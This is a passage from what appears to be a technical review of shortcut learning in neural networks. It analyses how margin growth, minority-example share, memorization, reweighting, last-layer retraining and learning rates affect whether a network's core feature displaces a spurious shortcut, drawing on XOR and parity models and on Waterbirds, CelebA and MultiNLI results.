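In the two-feature example, a single training example that contradicted the shortcut was enough for the core feature to eventually outweigh it. But a network also has to construct the core feature, and it may instead memorize the examples that contradict the shortcut, as the network trained on Waterbirds may have done. To study this construction without memorization, theorists train networks on fresh examples at every step. Their experiments also provide evidence about what happens to the shortcut once the network has learned the core feature.

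### A core feature that the network has to construct

In the XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar, each input has d coordinates, each equal to +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two coordinates agree, the third is the shortcut, and the rest are random. Four hidden ReLU units are enough to compute the label, one for each combination of signs of the first two coordinates.

Training starts from small random weights and goes through three phases. At first, some hidden units have a shortcut weight and an output weight with opposite signs, so these units lower the margins of majority examples. A very short phase corrects these signs.

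In the next phase, the shortcut weights grow exponentially until the network's output depends almost entirely on the third coordinate. The core weights can also grow exponentially in this phase, and nothing suppresses them yet. They fall behind because the shortcut weights' growth also includes a term that doesn't depend on their current size, and the corresponding term for the core weights is smaller by a factor of about √d.

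The third phase takes up most of the run. Majority examples now have margins close to some value γ, and minority examples have margins close to −γ. The shortcut weights grow at a relative rate proportional to

1 − p − 1/(1 + exp(−γ)),

which is roughly exp(−γ) − p once γ is large. The bound on the core feature's growth contains the factor exp(−γ), so the core feature is suppressed exponentially as the shortcut raises γ. Over the whole phase, the core weights increase by at most a power of log d.

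### What the theorem covers

LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem requires p to be far below 1/log d as d grows. It describes the network after on the order of log(d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate, or slightly fewer if the initial weights are larger. A network trained without the shortcut learns XOR in about as many steps, so the theorem compares the two cases after similar amounts of training. It does not cover what happens if training continues.

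The condition on p comes from the third phase. By the end of the theorem's training window, γ is of order log log d, so exp(−γ) is roughly 1/log d, and the shortcut is still growing only if p is smaller than exp(−γ). Log log d is about 1.5 for a hundred coordinates and 2.6 for a million, so the margins are still small at the end of the window, and the network still misclassifies nearly all minority examples.

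It is hard to say which real datasets meet the condition, because the theorem concerns a limit and doesn't give a usable cutoff. 1/log d falls from 0.22 for a hundred coordinates to 0.07 for a million. In an example run with a hundred coordinates and p = 0.1, the shortcut kept growing through the third phase and the core feature stayed small.

### A constant share of contradicting examples

If p stays constant as d grows, the shortcut weights stop growing when γ reaches

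γ* = ln((1 − p)/p),

the same equilibrium as in the two-feature example. For this case, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only simulations and the idealized single neuron mentioned with that example.

At the equilibrium, each majority example has a weight of p in the gradient and each minority example a weight of 1 − p. The average pull on the core feature is therefore

(1 − p)p + p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p).

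Half of this comes from the minority examples, however few they are. In the idealized neuron, the core feature's weight w grows in proportion to its own size, to this pull, and to the square of the neuron's output weight, which equals γ*. So w grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2p(1 − p)γ*.

It catches up with the shortcut's weight, √γ*, after a time

ln(√γ*/w₀)/R,

where w₀ is the size at which the core weight starts and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

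For p = 0.1 and w₀ = 0.01, γ* is 2.20 and R is 0.395, so the crossing takes ln(148)/0.395, or about 13 units of time. For p = 0.01, γ* rises to 4.60 but R falls to 0.091, and the crossing takes about 59 units. At a learning rate of 0.05, these times are roughly 250 and 1,200 steps.

| Minority share p | Pull on the core, relative to training without a shortcut | Crossing time, w₀ = 0.01 | Crossing time, w₀ = 0.0001 |
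|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36% | 13 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 4.0% | 59 | 110 |
| 0.001 | 0.40% | 404 | 737 |

These times are measured from when the shortcut reaches its equilibrium. If its weight also begins at 0.01, reaching equilibrium adds about 12 units of time for p = 0.1 and about 11 for p = 0.01.

The formula is compatible with the theorem. In the network, each hidden unit's core weight starts about √d times smaller than the unit's total weight, so ln(√γ*/w₀) is at least of order log d. Dividing by R gives a crossing time of at least about log d/(4p ln(1/p)), which exceeds any fixed multiple of log d once p is small enough. By this estimate, the theorem's training window ends long before the core feature could catch up.

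In the simulations with larger p, the network had ten hidden units and received 5,000 fresh examples per step. The shortcut weights first rose and then fell, which weakened the suppression. Several units learned the core feature around step 500, after about 2.5 million examples. Similar runs with 50 units eventually classified both groups perfectly, although the shortcut remained in the network.

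However, the formula describes an idealized neuron that learns both features, and the large output weight it gains from the shortcut speeds up its learning of the core feature. In the simulations, the units that learned the core feature had little weight on the shortcut. The formula is therefore better evidence for how the delay depends on p than for how long a network would take to learn the core feature.

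### Harder features and stronger shortcuts

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) ran a wider set of experiments with fresh data in *Complexity Matters*. They used two kinds of function on inputs of +1s and −1s for both the core feature and the shortcut. A parity is the product of a set of coordinates, and it gets exponentially harder to learn as the set grows. A staircase function is the sign of a sum such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term builds on the one before, so a network can learn it term by term. The main experiments used a two-layer network with 100 hidden units and set p to 0.1. The core feature was either a 10-coordinate parity, with a 4-coordinate parity as the shortcut, or a 14-step staircase, with a 7-step staircase as the shortcut.

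Simpler shortcuts delayed the core feature more, and even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature delayed it. Qiu and colleagues explain this by calculating the gradient on a part of the network that hasn't learned anything yet, while another part has already learned the shortcut as well as the data allow. The gradient towards the core feature is then smaller than it would be without the shortcut by a factor of

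4p(1 − p).

This is the same as the relative pull in the table above, since the pull without a shortcut is one half. A simple shortcut makes the slowdown start earlier, so the model learns the core feature at the lower rate for more of training.

As p fell, training time changed little until p reached about 0.2, then rose sharply. Qiu and colleagues suggest that below some value of p the shortcut's initial gradient exceeds the core feature's, and that strongly learned shortcut neurons are hard to unlearn. But the formula already accounts for part of this pattern, because it is nearly flat near p = 0.5. Its value is 0.96 at p = 0.4, 0.64 at p = 0.2 and 0.04 at p = 0.01.

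Even when the shortcut agreed with the label in 99% of examples, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly. In these experiments, which used unlimited data, having few contradicting examples delayed learning of the core feature but did not prevent it. This limits the argument from gradient starvation, at least where the network cannot memorize those examples.

The staircase experiments also show that a network can learn parts of the shortcut and the core feature at the same time, rather than one after the other. As a result, methods that look for minority examples among an early network's mistakes did badly on a limited-data version of this task. The intersection of the examples they selected and the true minority group stayed less than half the size of the union.

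### Outvoted or erased

After a network has learned the core feature, the shortcut can still contribute to its output but rarely change its answers, because the core feature contributes more. If training had erased the shortcut, it would contribute nothing, and a classifier trained on the network's hidden layer could not recover it.

To measure how much of the shortcut remained, Qiu and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict it from the hidden layer, using data in which the shortcut and the label were unrelated. When p was small, the shortcut stayed easy to recover long after the network had learned the core feature, even with added regularization, but when p was around 0.4, it weakened as the core feature strengthened.

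The paper explains the retention with a simplified network whose output is the core feature times γ_c plus the shortcut times γ_s. It incorrectly states that the best value of γ_s goes to zero as γ_c grows without limit. This is wrong because the loss is the one from the two-feature example, in which the shortcut's contribution settles at half of ln((1 − p)/p). The corrected value fits the paper's experiments better. It is 2.30 for p = 0.01 and 1.10 for p = 0.1, but only 0.20 for p = 0.4, where the shortcut did fade.

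On ordinary examples, an outweighed shortcut and an erased one may never lead to different answers. The difference appears when the core feature is weak, for instance when a bird is blurred or half hidden. In the two-feature example with p = 0.05, the core feature contributes 3.13 and the shortcut 1.56 at t = 70, so a contradictory background determines the answer once the core's contribution falls below half its usual size. By t = 3,700, it would have to fall below a fifth. If the shortcut had been erased, the background could not change the answer however faint the bird was. The difference also appears when the shortcut is unusually strong, as with the vivid backgrounds in that example.

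Further training can also expose what remains of the shortcut. If the shortcut predicts the labels again in new data, a network that kept the relevant hidden units only needs to increase their output weights, while one that had erased them would have to relearn the shortcut from scratch.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) provides evidence that ordinary image classifiers retain the shortcut. It describes a way to find shortcut-following examples with a fully trained network, by applying a fixed perturbation to each training image and recording whether the predicted label changes. Rebalancing the training data using these results raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. The network's responses at the end of training therefore still separated many of the images that followed the shortcut from those that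 contradicted it.

### Retraining the last layer

If a network has learned the core feature but the shortcut outweighs it, changing the output weights should be enough to make the network use the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They froze all but the last layer of a trained network, then used logistic regression to fit a new last layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size.

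Before introducing the method, they trained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested them both on images with backgrounds and on images of birds against plain grey.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| p = 0.05 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| p = 0 | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on plain grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

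The network trained with p = 0 is the clearest case of a shortcut outweighing a core feature. It recognized birds without backgrounds almost as well as any of the other networks, but did worse than chance in its worst group when backgrounds were present. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's output for a whole image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird and the background separately. It is therefore reasonable to describe these networks as adding a core contribution and a shortcut contribution, as in the two-feature example.

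Some of the gap in the second row (p = 0.05) may have causes other than a learned shortcut, such as distraction by the background. The network in the last row was trained only on birds against grey, so it could not have learned the background as a shortcut from those images, but it also lost about 20 points when backgrounds appeared.

All four networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have been able to recognize birds before training on Waterbirds. To check whether a network can learn the core feature despite the shortcut, Kirichenko and colleagues trained smaller networks, apparently without pretraining, on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The shortcut was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the core feature was another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck.

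When no training examples contradicted the shortcut (p = 0), worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer still recovered the core feature with high accuracy for the digits and the clothing, but not for the vehicles. When p was 0.01 or 0.05, a new last layer recovered the core feature for all three almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut could classify them. One contradicting example in a hundred was therefore enough here for the network to represent the core feature, even though its answers still depended heavily on the shortcut.

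Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same method to compare ordinary training with group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO reached 90.6%. With the last layer retrained, ordinary training reached 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across their datasets, specialized training methods gained at most one or two points over ordinary training after this retraining. Group DRO's advantage therefore came mostly from how the last layer weighted the features.

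Retraining the last layer is also a small test of margin maximization. It fits a linear classifier with the logistic loss, so the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies if the data are separable and there is no regularization. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) at first suspected that the method worked because the new layer approached a max-margin solution that ignores the shortcut. Their experiments suggested that it worked because of group balance instead.

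The experiments varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, both in the original training set and in the data for the new layer. Retraining helped substantially only when the new data were better balanced than the old, and it hurt when they were less balanced. The retrained networks reached about the same worst-group accuracy as networks trained from the outset at the new ratio. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the two accuracies had a correlation above 0.9.

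The two-feature example predicts this dependence on balance. Fitting the last layer to equally large groups sets p to one half, which makes the shortcut's equilibrium contribution, ½ ln((1 − p)/p), zero. Fitting it to data with the old p leads back to the old equilibrium. Hill and colleagues' result is thus evidence against the claim that late training removes the shortcut regardless of the data, at least within ordinary training times and on fixed features.

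Qiu and colleagues measured how retraining changed the output weights in the parity task. Before retraining, the average weight was 1.53 for neurons that carried the core feature and 0.97 for those that carried the shortcut. Retraining on balanced data reduced these averages to 0.57 and 0.01. Retraining on data from the original biased distribution reduced them to 0.57 and 0.16, leaving the shortcut neurons with far more influence. The hidden layer didn't change in either case, so it still encoded the shortcut even after balanced retraining, when the output layer barely used it.

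### Whether separate neurons carry the two features

This remedy works best when different neurons carry the core feature and the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues found this division in their parity and staircase experiments, including one with a four-layer network. Neurons that learned the shortcut early kept their weights on it, and the core feature emerged in other neurons. In a simplified setting, they proved that shortcut neurons get no gradient towards the core feature. A small network might never learn the core feature, because too many of its neurons have already learned the shortcut.

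Retraining the last layer of image classifiers, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the shortcut, put large weights on largely different sets of neurons. On Waterbirds, 135 neurons had large weights for the bird and 72 for the background, with only 6 in both sets. The corresponding counts on CelebA were 149, 134 and 12.

Chew and Wang (2026) measured responses to shortcut and core features more directly in *Deep Attention Reweighting*. Their images combined a handwritten digit, which was the shortcut, with a photograph, which was the core feature. They replaced one part at a time, recorded how much the network's response changed, and expressed the photograph's effect as a percentage of the two effects combined. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18, many channels scored around 50%, so each responded to both parts of the image.

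For the network's output, the photograph's share was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after retraining the last layer. It was 95.6% for a network trained on images whose digits didn't predict the label. Retraining therefore removed a little under half of the digit's excess influence.

Chew and Wang attribute the rest to the step that averages each channel over the whole image before the last layer. In most locations, a channel responded to either the digit or the photograph, but averaging mixed the two. When they replaced the average with a trainable weighting of locations and fitted it on balanced data, the photograph's share rose to 95.2%. When they fitted the weighting to predict the digit instead, the photograph's share was 6.1%. So the frozen layers still held nearly everything needed to use either feature alone.

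These measurements are compatible with the small overlap that Qiu and colleagues counted. They found that two nearly separate sets of neurons are enough to predict the two features, but individual neurons could still respond to both. In convolutional networks, the shortcut can apparently remain in the same channels that carry the core feature, where no choice of output weights can fully remove it.

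### Fresh examples and a fixed training set

The experiments with fresh data suggest that the core feature eventually outweighs the shortcut for any constant p. But most real training sets are fixed, and a network can memorize the examples that contradict the shortcut. For p = 0.05, the pull on the core feature is 0.095 when the shortcut is at its equilibrium, and with fresh examples it stays near that level until the core feature has grown substantially. If the network instead memorizes the contradicting examples and gives every training example a margin of 5, the pull is at most 0.0067, about 14 times smaller than 0.095. At a margin of 10, it is about 2,100 times smaller.

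On a fixed training set, then, the model has to learn the core feature before it memorizes the contradicting examples, because memorizing them removes the errors that drive that learning. The number of distinct contradicting examples should matter as well as their share, because each new one adds something to memorize. If memorizing them takes little parameter norm, even the max-margin solution may keep the shortcut, as the theorems on memorization through noise showed for linear classifiers.

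Qiu and colleagues repeated their parity experiments with 20,000 fixed examples, about 2% of all possible inputs of 20 coordinates. In many runs, the network's final answers correlated little with the core feature, and the outcome depended heavily on the random initial weights. With 40,000 examples, performance still suffered badly when p was below 0.1. They did not test whether the networks had memorized the exceptions. Parities are hard to learn from a limited sample even without a shortcut, so these failures have more than one possible cause.

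Waterbirds is also a small dataset, and Qiu and colleagues report that a network starting from random weights fails to learn the birds at all. Chew and Wang had less extreme results with a randomly initialized ResNet18, which reached 67.4% on minority groups after training on images that included a small balanced dataset. Retraining the last layer on the balanced data raised this only to 73.3%, far below the 91.1% that Izmailov and colleagues reached with a pretrained network. The measures and architectures differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the core feature in the well-known Waterbirds results came from pretraining. So although those results are good evidence that a network can hold a core feature it does not use, they only weakly support the claim that it learns one late in training.

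More data of the same kind may not help much either. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* reports that ordinary training on a selected tenth of Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33 points. The selection method, which needed no group labels, scored the difficulty of the bird and the background separately and chose informative images both with and without the usual background. Removing most of the majority examples evidently helped more than it hurt, though the selection also changed how difficult the remaining birds were.

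### An experiment that would settle the point

None of these studies varied the share of contradicting examples, p, independently of their number. Copying each contradicting image ten times would raise p without giving the network anything new to memorize. Adding new contradicting images and enough majority images to keep p constant would give it more to memorize. The copies should help if the core feature is held back mainly by its weak gradient, but if memorization is the obstacle, new images should help much more than copies.

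The networks would have to start from random weights and train without weight decay until well after they fit the training set. A parallel run would receive fresh examples at every step. Pasting birds onto new backgrounds can produce new combinations but not new birds, so the experiment would also need generated data, such as parities.

The experimenters would replace the core feature and the shortcut separately, as Chew and Wang did, and measure the effect of each on the output at logarithmically spaced points in training. They would also weaken the core feature to see when the shortcut takes over, and test whether the shortcut can still be recovered from the hidden layer. If the core feature's share of the output kept rising in the fresh-data run but stalled in the fixed-data run once training accuracy reached 100%, that would point to memorization. If it stalled in both, the likelier cause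 would be that the core feature is hard for the network to construct. If the shortcut lost its effect on the output but remained easy to recover from the hidden layer, training would have suppressed its use without removing it from the network.

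## How long displacement takes

Displacement can take longer than any practical training run, even when nothing prevents the core feature from displacing the shortcut. In the two-feature example with p = 0.05, the shortcut's contribution b took 5.7 million units of time to fall to 10% of the core's contribution a. Whether longer training is a practical remedy in real networks depends on how much of this slowness carries over to them.

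### Statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues call this kind of delay statistical skew. Geometric skew makes the max-margin solution itself rely on the shortcut, whereas statistical skew only slows gradient descent on its way to a solution that doesn't. Their Theorem 2 covers linear classifiers with any number of core inputs. It assumes that these inputs have the same distribution in majority and minority examples, and that training starts from zero and minimizes the exponential loss. Up to constant factors, the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core's then lies between

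ln[(2 − p) / (1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t and ln[(1 − p)/p] / ln t.

Both bounds are zero at p = ½. As p shrinks, the upper bound grows without limit while the lower bound approaches ln 2 / ln t, so this version's bounds don't determine how strongly the delay depends on p. The full version also includes the shortcut's scale B. As B grows, the full version's upper and lower bounds on b both approach ½ ln((1 − p)/p), the value from the two-feature example.

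That value has a large effect on timing. For b/a to reach a given level, a must grow in proportion to b, and each additional unit of a multiplies the training time by about 2.7. For large B, the two-feature equations give:

| Minority share p | Shortcut b late in training | Time until b/a falls to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 430 |
| 0.05 | 1.47 | 3,700 |
| 0.01 | 2.30 | 490,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.45 | 500 million |

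Nagarajan and colleagues looked for statistical skew in networks by changing p without changing the set of distinct images. Their shortcut was an extra image channel, either all on or all off. The control dataset contained every MNIST digit twice, once with the shortcut matching the label and once with it contradicting the label. They then copied the matching examples until these outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Copies add no constraints to the max-margin problem, so any extra reliance on the shortcut had to come from the training process.

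A fully connected network trained on the enlarged MNIST dataset was more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut than one trained on the control set. The copies made the dataset 5.5 times as large, so with the same number of epochs, the more vulnerable network also took more gradient steps. A ResNet on CIFAR-10, with coloured lines as the shortcut, was also more vulnerable when trained on the enlarged dataset than on the control set. Even the CIFAR-10 network trained on the control set was not fully robust, which Nagarajan and colleagues suspect has to do with how networks learn representations.

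### How far ordinary runs get

Training loss tracks the progress of margin maximization better than the number of epochs does, because it shows how large the margins have become. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks for longer than usual, on CelebA for about three times the standard number of steps. They ended with average training losses of roughly 0.0001 on Waterbirds, 0.001 on CelebA and CivilComments, and 0.01 on MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a network judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words such as "never" are the shortcut.

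In the two-feature example with p = 0.05 and large B, these losses correspond to the following stages:

| Average training loss | Core a | b/a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.75 | 41% |
| 0.001 | 6.1 | 24% |
| 0.0001 | 8.4 | 18% |

A linear classifier trained this far would still rely substantially on the shortcut, even though its max-margin solution does not use it.

By another measure, most of these runs had not reached the stage that the theory of neural networks covers. Lyu and Li's analysis starts once the summed training loss falls below 0.693. On the 4,795 Waterbirds images, an average loss of 0.0001 gives a sum of 0.48, just below that limit. On the 162,770 CelebA images, an average loss of 0.001 gives a sum of 163, and the average would have to fall to about 0.000004 to reach the limit. This criterion is stricter than necessary, since a network can fit every example before meeting it.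 Still, it suggests that results on large datasets mostly describe the approach to the late phase and its beginning.

### The favoured group can change more than once

How a classifier treats a group at one checkpoint is a poor guide to how it will treat that group later. Jain and colleagues solved a model in which the inputs form two clusters centred on opposite points, each with its own linear rule for the labels. They measured training time as the number of examples divided by the number of input dimensions.

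Let v be the squared distance of each centre from the origin, Δ the average variance within the clusters, Δ₂ the average squared variance, and η the learning rate. The dynamics have three timescales:

- 1/(η(v + Δ)) for learning the direction that separates the clusters,
- 1/(ηΔ) for learning the labelling rules,
- 1/(η(2Δ − ηΔ₂)) for the length of the weight vector.

In one example, v is 100 and η is 0.03. Cluster A holds 75% of the data and has variance 0.1, and cluster B has variance 0.5. The timescales are about 0.33, 167 and 84. The classifier favours A at first, because A is larger and its labels are less evenly split, so the position of the cluster alone predicts many of them. It then favours B, whose larger variance makes its rule faster to learn. Finally, it favours A again. The two rules differ slightly, so the classifier can't fit both, and it ends closer to the rule of the cluster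 with the larger product of share of the data and standard deviation (0.24 for A and 0.18 for B).

Jain and colleagues reproduced such reversals in a two-layer network trained to detect rotated digits. With CIFAR-10 photographs, changing a group's share of the data had almost no effect until near the end of training.

The model uses squared loss, so none of this involves a growing margin. The final preference for A is also not a shortcut in the sense used here, because the core rule differs between the clusters. But the results show that measuring worst-group accuracy only once early and once late can miss a rise and fall in between.

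*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* describes how one such shift begins. While a network still behaves like a linear model, the growth of majority margins always slows. The rate of change of minority margins is already increasing, even if a strong shortcut makes those margins shrink at first.

### Why reweighting wears off

If the shortcut leads because majority examples dominate the early gradient, giving minority examples more weight should help. Under the exponential loss, multiplying an example's loss by q has a simple effect, because

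q exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln q)).

For p = 0.05, balancing the groups means weighting minority examples 19 times as heavily, which is equivalent to subtracting 2.94 from their margins. This matters a great deal when margins are around 3, but at a margin of 100 it is a 3% adjustment, and in the limit it does not affect the direction of a linear classifier.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends this analysis to weights that change during training but settle at positive values. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss.) Training still drives the loss on every example to zero. In finite training runs, *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) finds that the weights do affect generalization, by changing the margin.

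Reweighting the loss helps early in training for a separate reason, which is that the network learns to distinguish large and small classes at a more even pace. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small convolutional network on four digit classes, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the large classes apart by step 40, separate large from small classes by step 150, and tell the small classes apart only at step 183. With a reweighted loss, it made balanced progress on all three distinctions by step 70.

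They explain this with a simplified model that adjusts each example's internal representation directly. The time it takes to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to that distinction's strength in the matrix of labels. If the large classes have R times as many examples as the small ones, learning to tell the large classes apart takes 1/√R as long as learning to tell the small ones apart. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size bring both times to 1/√(R + 1) of the small classes' original time. For R = 10, the model learns to tell the small classes apart 3.3 times sooner, and the large ones at almost the same time as before.

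Both versions of the model end at the same solution, because the model has enough parameters to fit the labels exactly whatever the weights. It uses squared loss and unequal classes, so it doesn't describe margin maximization or shortcuts. But as in the calculation above, the weights change the order of learning more than the final solution.

Early reweighting requires knowing early which examples contradict the shortcut. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved that in the first training steps of a two-layer network, the shortcut's contribution grows in proportion to its squared magnitude and to the imbalance between the groups. The network therefore gives majority and minority examples clearly different outputs. Their method clusters these outputs in the first few epochs and then samples the smaller clusters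 more often, without group labels.

### Worst-group accuracy over long runs

Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO, which focuses training on the group with the highest loss. They tested both methods on three datasets, after a few epochs and again at convergence. The figures are test accuracies for the group with the lowest accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary, stopped early | Ordinary, converged | Group DRO, stopped early | Group DRO, converged |
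|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.7% | 60.0% | 86.0% | 76.9% |
| CelebA | 25.0% | 41.1% | 88.3% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 65.7% | 77.7% | 66.4% |

Longer training helped the ordinary networks on the two image datasets and hurt the group DRO networks on all three datasets. On CelebA and MultiNLI, the two methods ended up performing almost equally, which is expected if the group weights lose their influence. On Waterbirds, group DRO kept a 17-point lead, possibly because the run was too short for the advantage to disappear or because early weighting left the network with different features.

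The rise from 6.7% to 60.0% on Waterbirds is weak evidence for displacement by a growing margin. The network that stopped early classified only 7.1% of its worst training group correctly, so the comparison includes the whole period in which longer training fit those images. Sagawa and colleagues did not report how much of the gain came after the network classified every training image correctly.

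Strong weight decay raised worst-group accuracy under group DRO and lowered it under ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues increased the penalty from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, which prevented the networks from fitting all the training data. Worst-group accuracy was then 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA with group DRO. With ordinary training it was 21.3% and 37.8%, because the network failed to fit the rare examples. Stronger weight decay did not help on MultiNLI.

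Making a network larger has a similar effect to training it longer, because a larger network can fit more exceptions. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* used a loss that gave every group equal total weight. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group and 25.6% of its worst test group. The widest networks fit all the training data but misclassified more than 60% of their worst test group. For a classifier built on fixed image features from Waterbirds, worst-group test error rose from 26.6% to at least 42.4% once the model was large enough to fit all the training data.

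Reweighting failed, but discarding majority examples let a large model trained on less than 5% of the data do about as well as a small model trained on all of it. Discarding examples removes constraints from the max-margin problem, whereas reweighting leaves them all in place.

LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes, without using group labels, by either sampling the smaller class more often or giving it more weight. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy then collapsed as training continued and ended no better than without balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class, such as blond men in CelebA, whose few images the network trains on repeatedly. Well-timed early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse.

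Deleting examples from the larger class helped on CelebA but hurt on Waterbirds, where it cut the already small group of landbirds on water from 184 images to about 56.

### How networks fit the exceptions

Recent work suggests that networks often fit minority examples late in training without learning a rule that works on new ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that its models often classified minority training examples perfectly but did poorly on minority test examples. *FairDropout* (2025) shows the same gap on CelebA. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), interfering with a small set of neurons sharply lowered training accuracy on minority examples but barely changed it on majority examples.

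*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* reports that, in a single Waterbirds run, blurring the training images changed the network's prediction for about 70% of minority images but only 7.3% and 3.5% of images in the two majority groups. The paper interprets this as a sign of memorization. But blur removes fine detail from the bird and leaves the background colours, so a network that had learned to recognize birds and still relied partly on the background would show much the same pattern.

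These results come from networks measured only after training. They suggest that memorization is a likely obstacle to displacement, but they do not show whether reliance on the shortcut was still falling when training stopped.

### Large learning rates

The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, can also change the outcome. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained most of their networks at a constant rate until the networks classified all the training data correctly. Across synthetic data, altered digits and photographs, higher rates improved accuracy on test sets where the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Networks trained at higher rates also responded more to the core feature. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet showed the same pattern on CelebA and Waterbirds.

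Barsbey and colleagues propose an explanation that starts with a network that already relies on the shortcut. A high learning rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong about minority examples. Multiplying all outputs by k shrinks the majority loss exponentially, while the minority loss grows in proportion to k.

Suppose minority examples make up a fraction p = 0.025 of the training data, as in two of the datasets studied, and margins are 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority. Minority examples then account for about 10% of the loss and 7% of the total weight in the gradient. If the network's outputs become five times as large, these shares rise to 95% and 79%. The resulting large updates disrupt the part of the network that relies on the shortcut. With very small steps this imbalance should not arise, because the shortcut stops growing when the two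 groups' gradients cancel, here at a margin of 3.7.

Barsbey and colleagues found that test accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of the loss that minority examples accounted for at any point in training. Both depend on the learning rate, so the correlation does not establish that one causes the other. A step at a rate of 0.1 also covers 100 times as much training time, in the units used here, as a step at 0.001, so some of the benefit of a higher rate could come from getting further along the same path. The main runs ended at 100% training accuracy, so they mostly show what happens before the late phase.

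The choice of optimizer matters even at equal training loss. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent on staircase functions like those of Qiu and colleagues. At the lowest loss that both reached, the network trained with Adam encoded more of the core feature and less of the shortcut. Adam's greater speed alone can't explain this difference. But Adam doesn't necessarily help on data with many noise inputs, where it may make memorization easier.

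### Faster displacement or a timely stop

Group reweighting can speed up displacement if statistical skew is the only obstacle. In the two-feature example, equal group weights keep b at zero if used from the start, and they also work late in training. Suppose training with B = 10 and p = 0.05 has reduced the loss to 0.001, so b/a is 24%. After a switch to equal weights, b falls by a factor of e in about 4 units of time. Without the switch, halving b/a would take more than 400,000 units. If the network can memorize the minority examples, however, equal weights may only make it do so sooner, as the results on CelebA suggest.

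Dividing the learning rate by the current loss speeds up displacement. In the two-feature example, a then grows by about 1 per unit of time, so b/a reaches 10% about 13 units after the core overtakes the shortcut, instead of 5.7 million. Training approaches its late-phase solution faster whatever that solution is, so if it relies on the shortcut, the harm would also come sooner.

Nagarajan and colleagues recommend weight decay against statistical skew because it is known to speed up convergence to the max-margin solution. The two-feature example does not support this for a fixed penalty. With a coefficient of 0.0001 and large B, a stops growing at about 6.5 and b/a stays near 23%, while training without a penalty eventually brings the ratio below that level. In the grokking experiments, weight decay determined when the network switched solutions because the memorizing solution needed weights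 too large to sustain under the penalty, but a shortcut may not need such large weights.

Early stopping does not displace shortcut features. Combined with group DRO, it preserves a good solution by ending training before the network memorizes the exceptions. Strong weight decay also preserves that solution, by penalizing the large weights that memorization requires. In ordinary training, stopping early ends training when the network depends most on the shortcut. Large learning rates probably speed up displacement, but most of the evidence comes from the early phase of training.

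Researchers could settle the matter by comparing a network with the solution its last layer is converging to, which they can compute without waiting for training to reach it. At several points after the network classifies every training example correctly, they would freeze the other layers, solve directly for the max-margin last layer on the original, unbalanced training set, and compare its worst-group test accuracy with the network's own. If the computed layer did much better, statistical skew would be limiting the network's accuracy, and longer training or larger steps should help. If it did no better, training that layer further would not help, and any improvement would have to come from different data or from changes in the hidden layers. Repeating the test as the loss falls from 0.01 to 0.000001 would show whether such changes in the hidden layers still happen that late.

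## Whether the margin is the cause

Some loss functions stop margins from growing. If margin growth makes networks rely on shortcuts, training with these losses should reduce that reliance. Pezeshki et al. and Puli et al. reported large improvements with such losses, but other researchers found shortcut learning even with losses that keep margins small.

### Margins in parameter space and in input space

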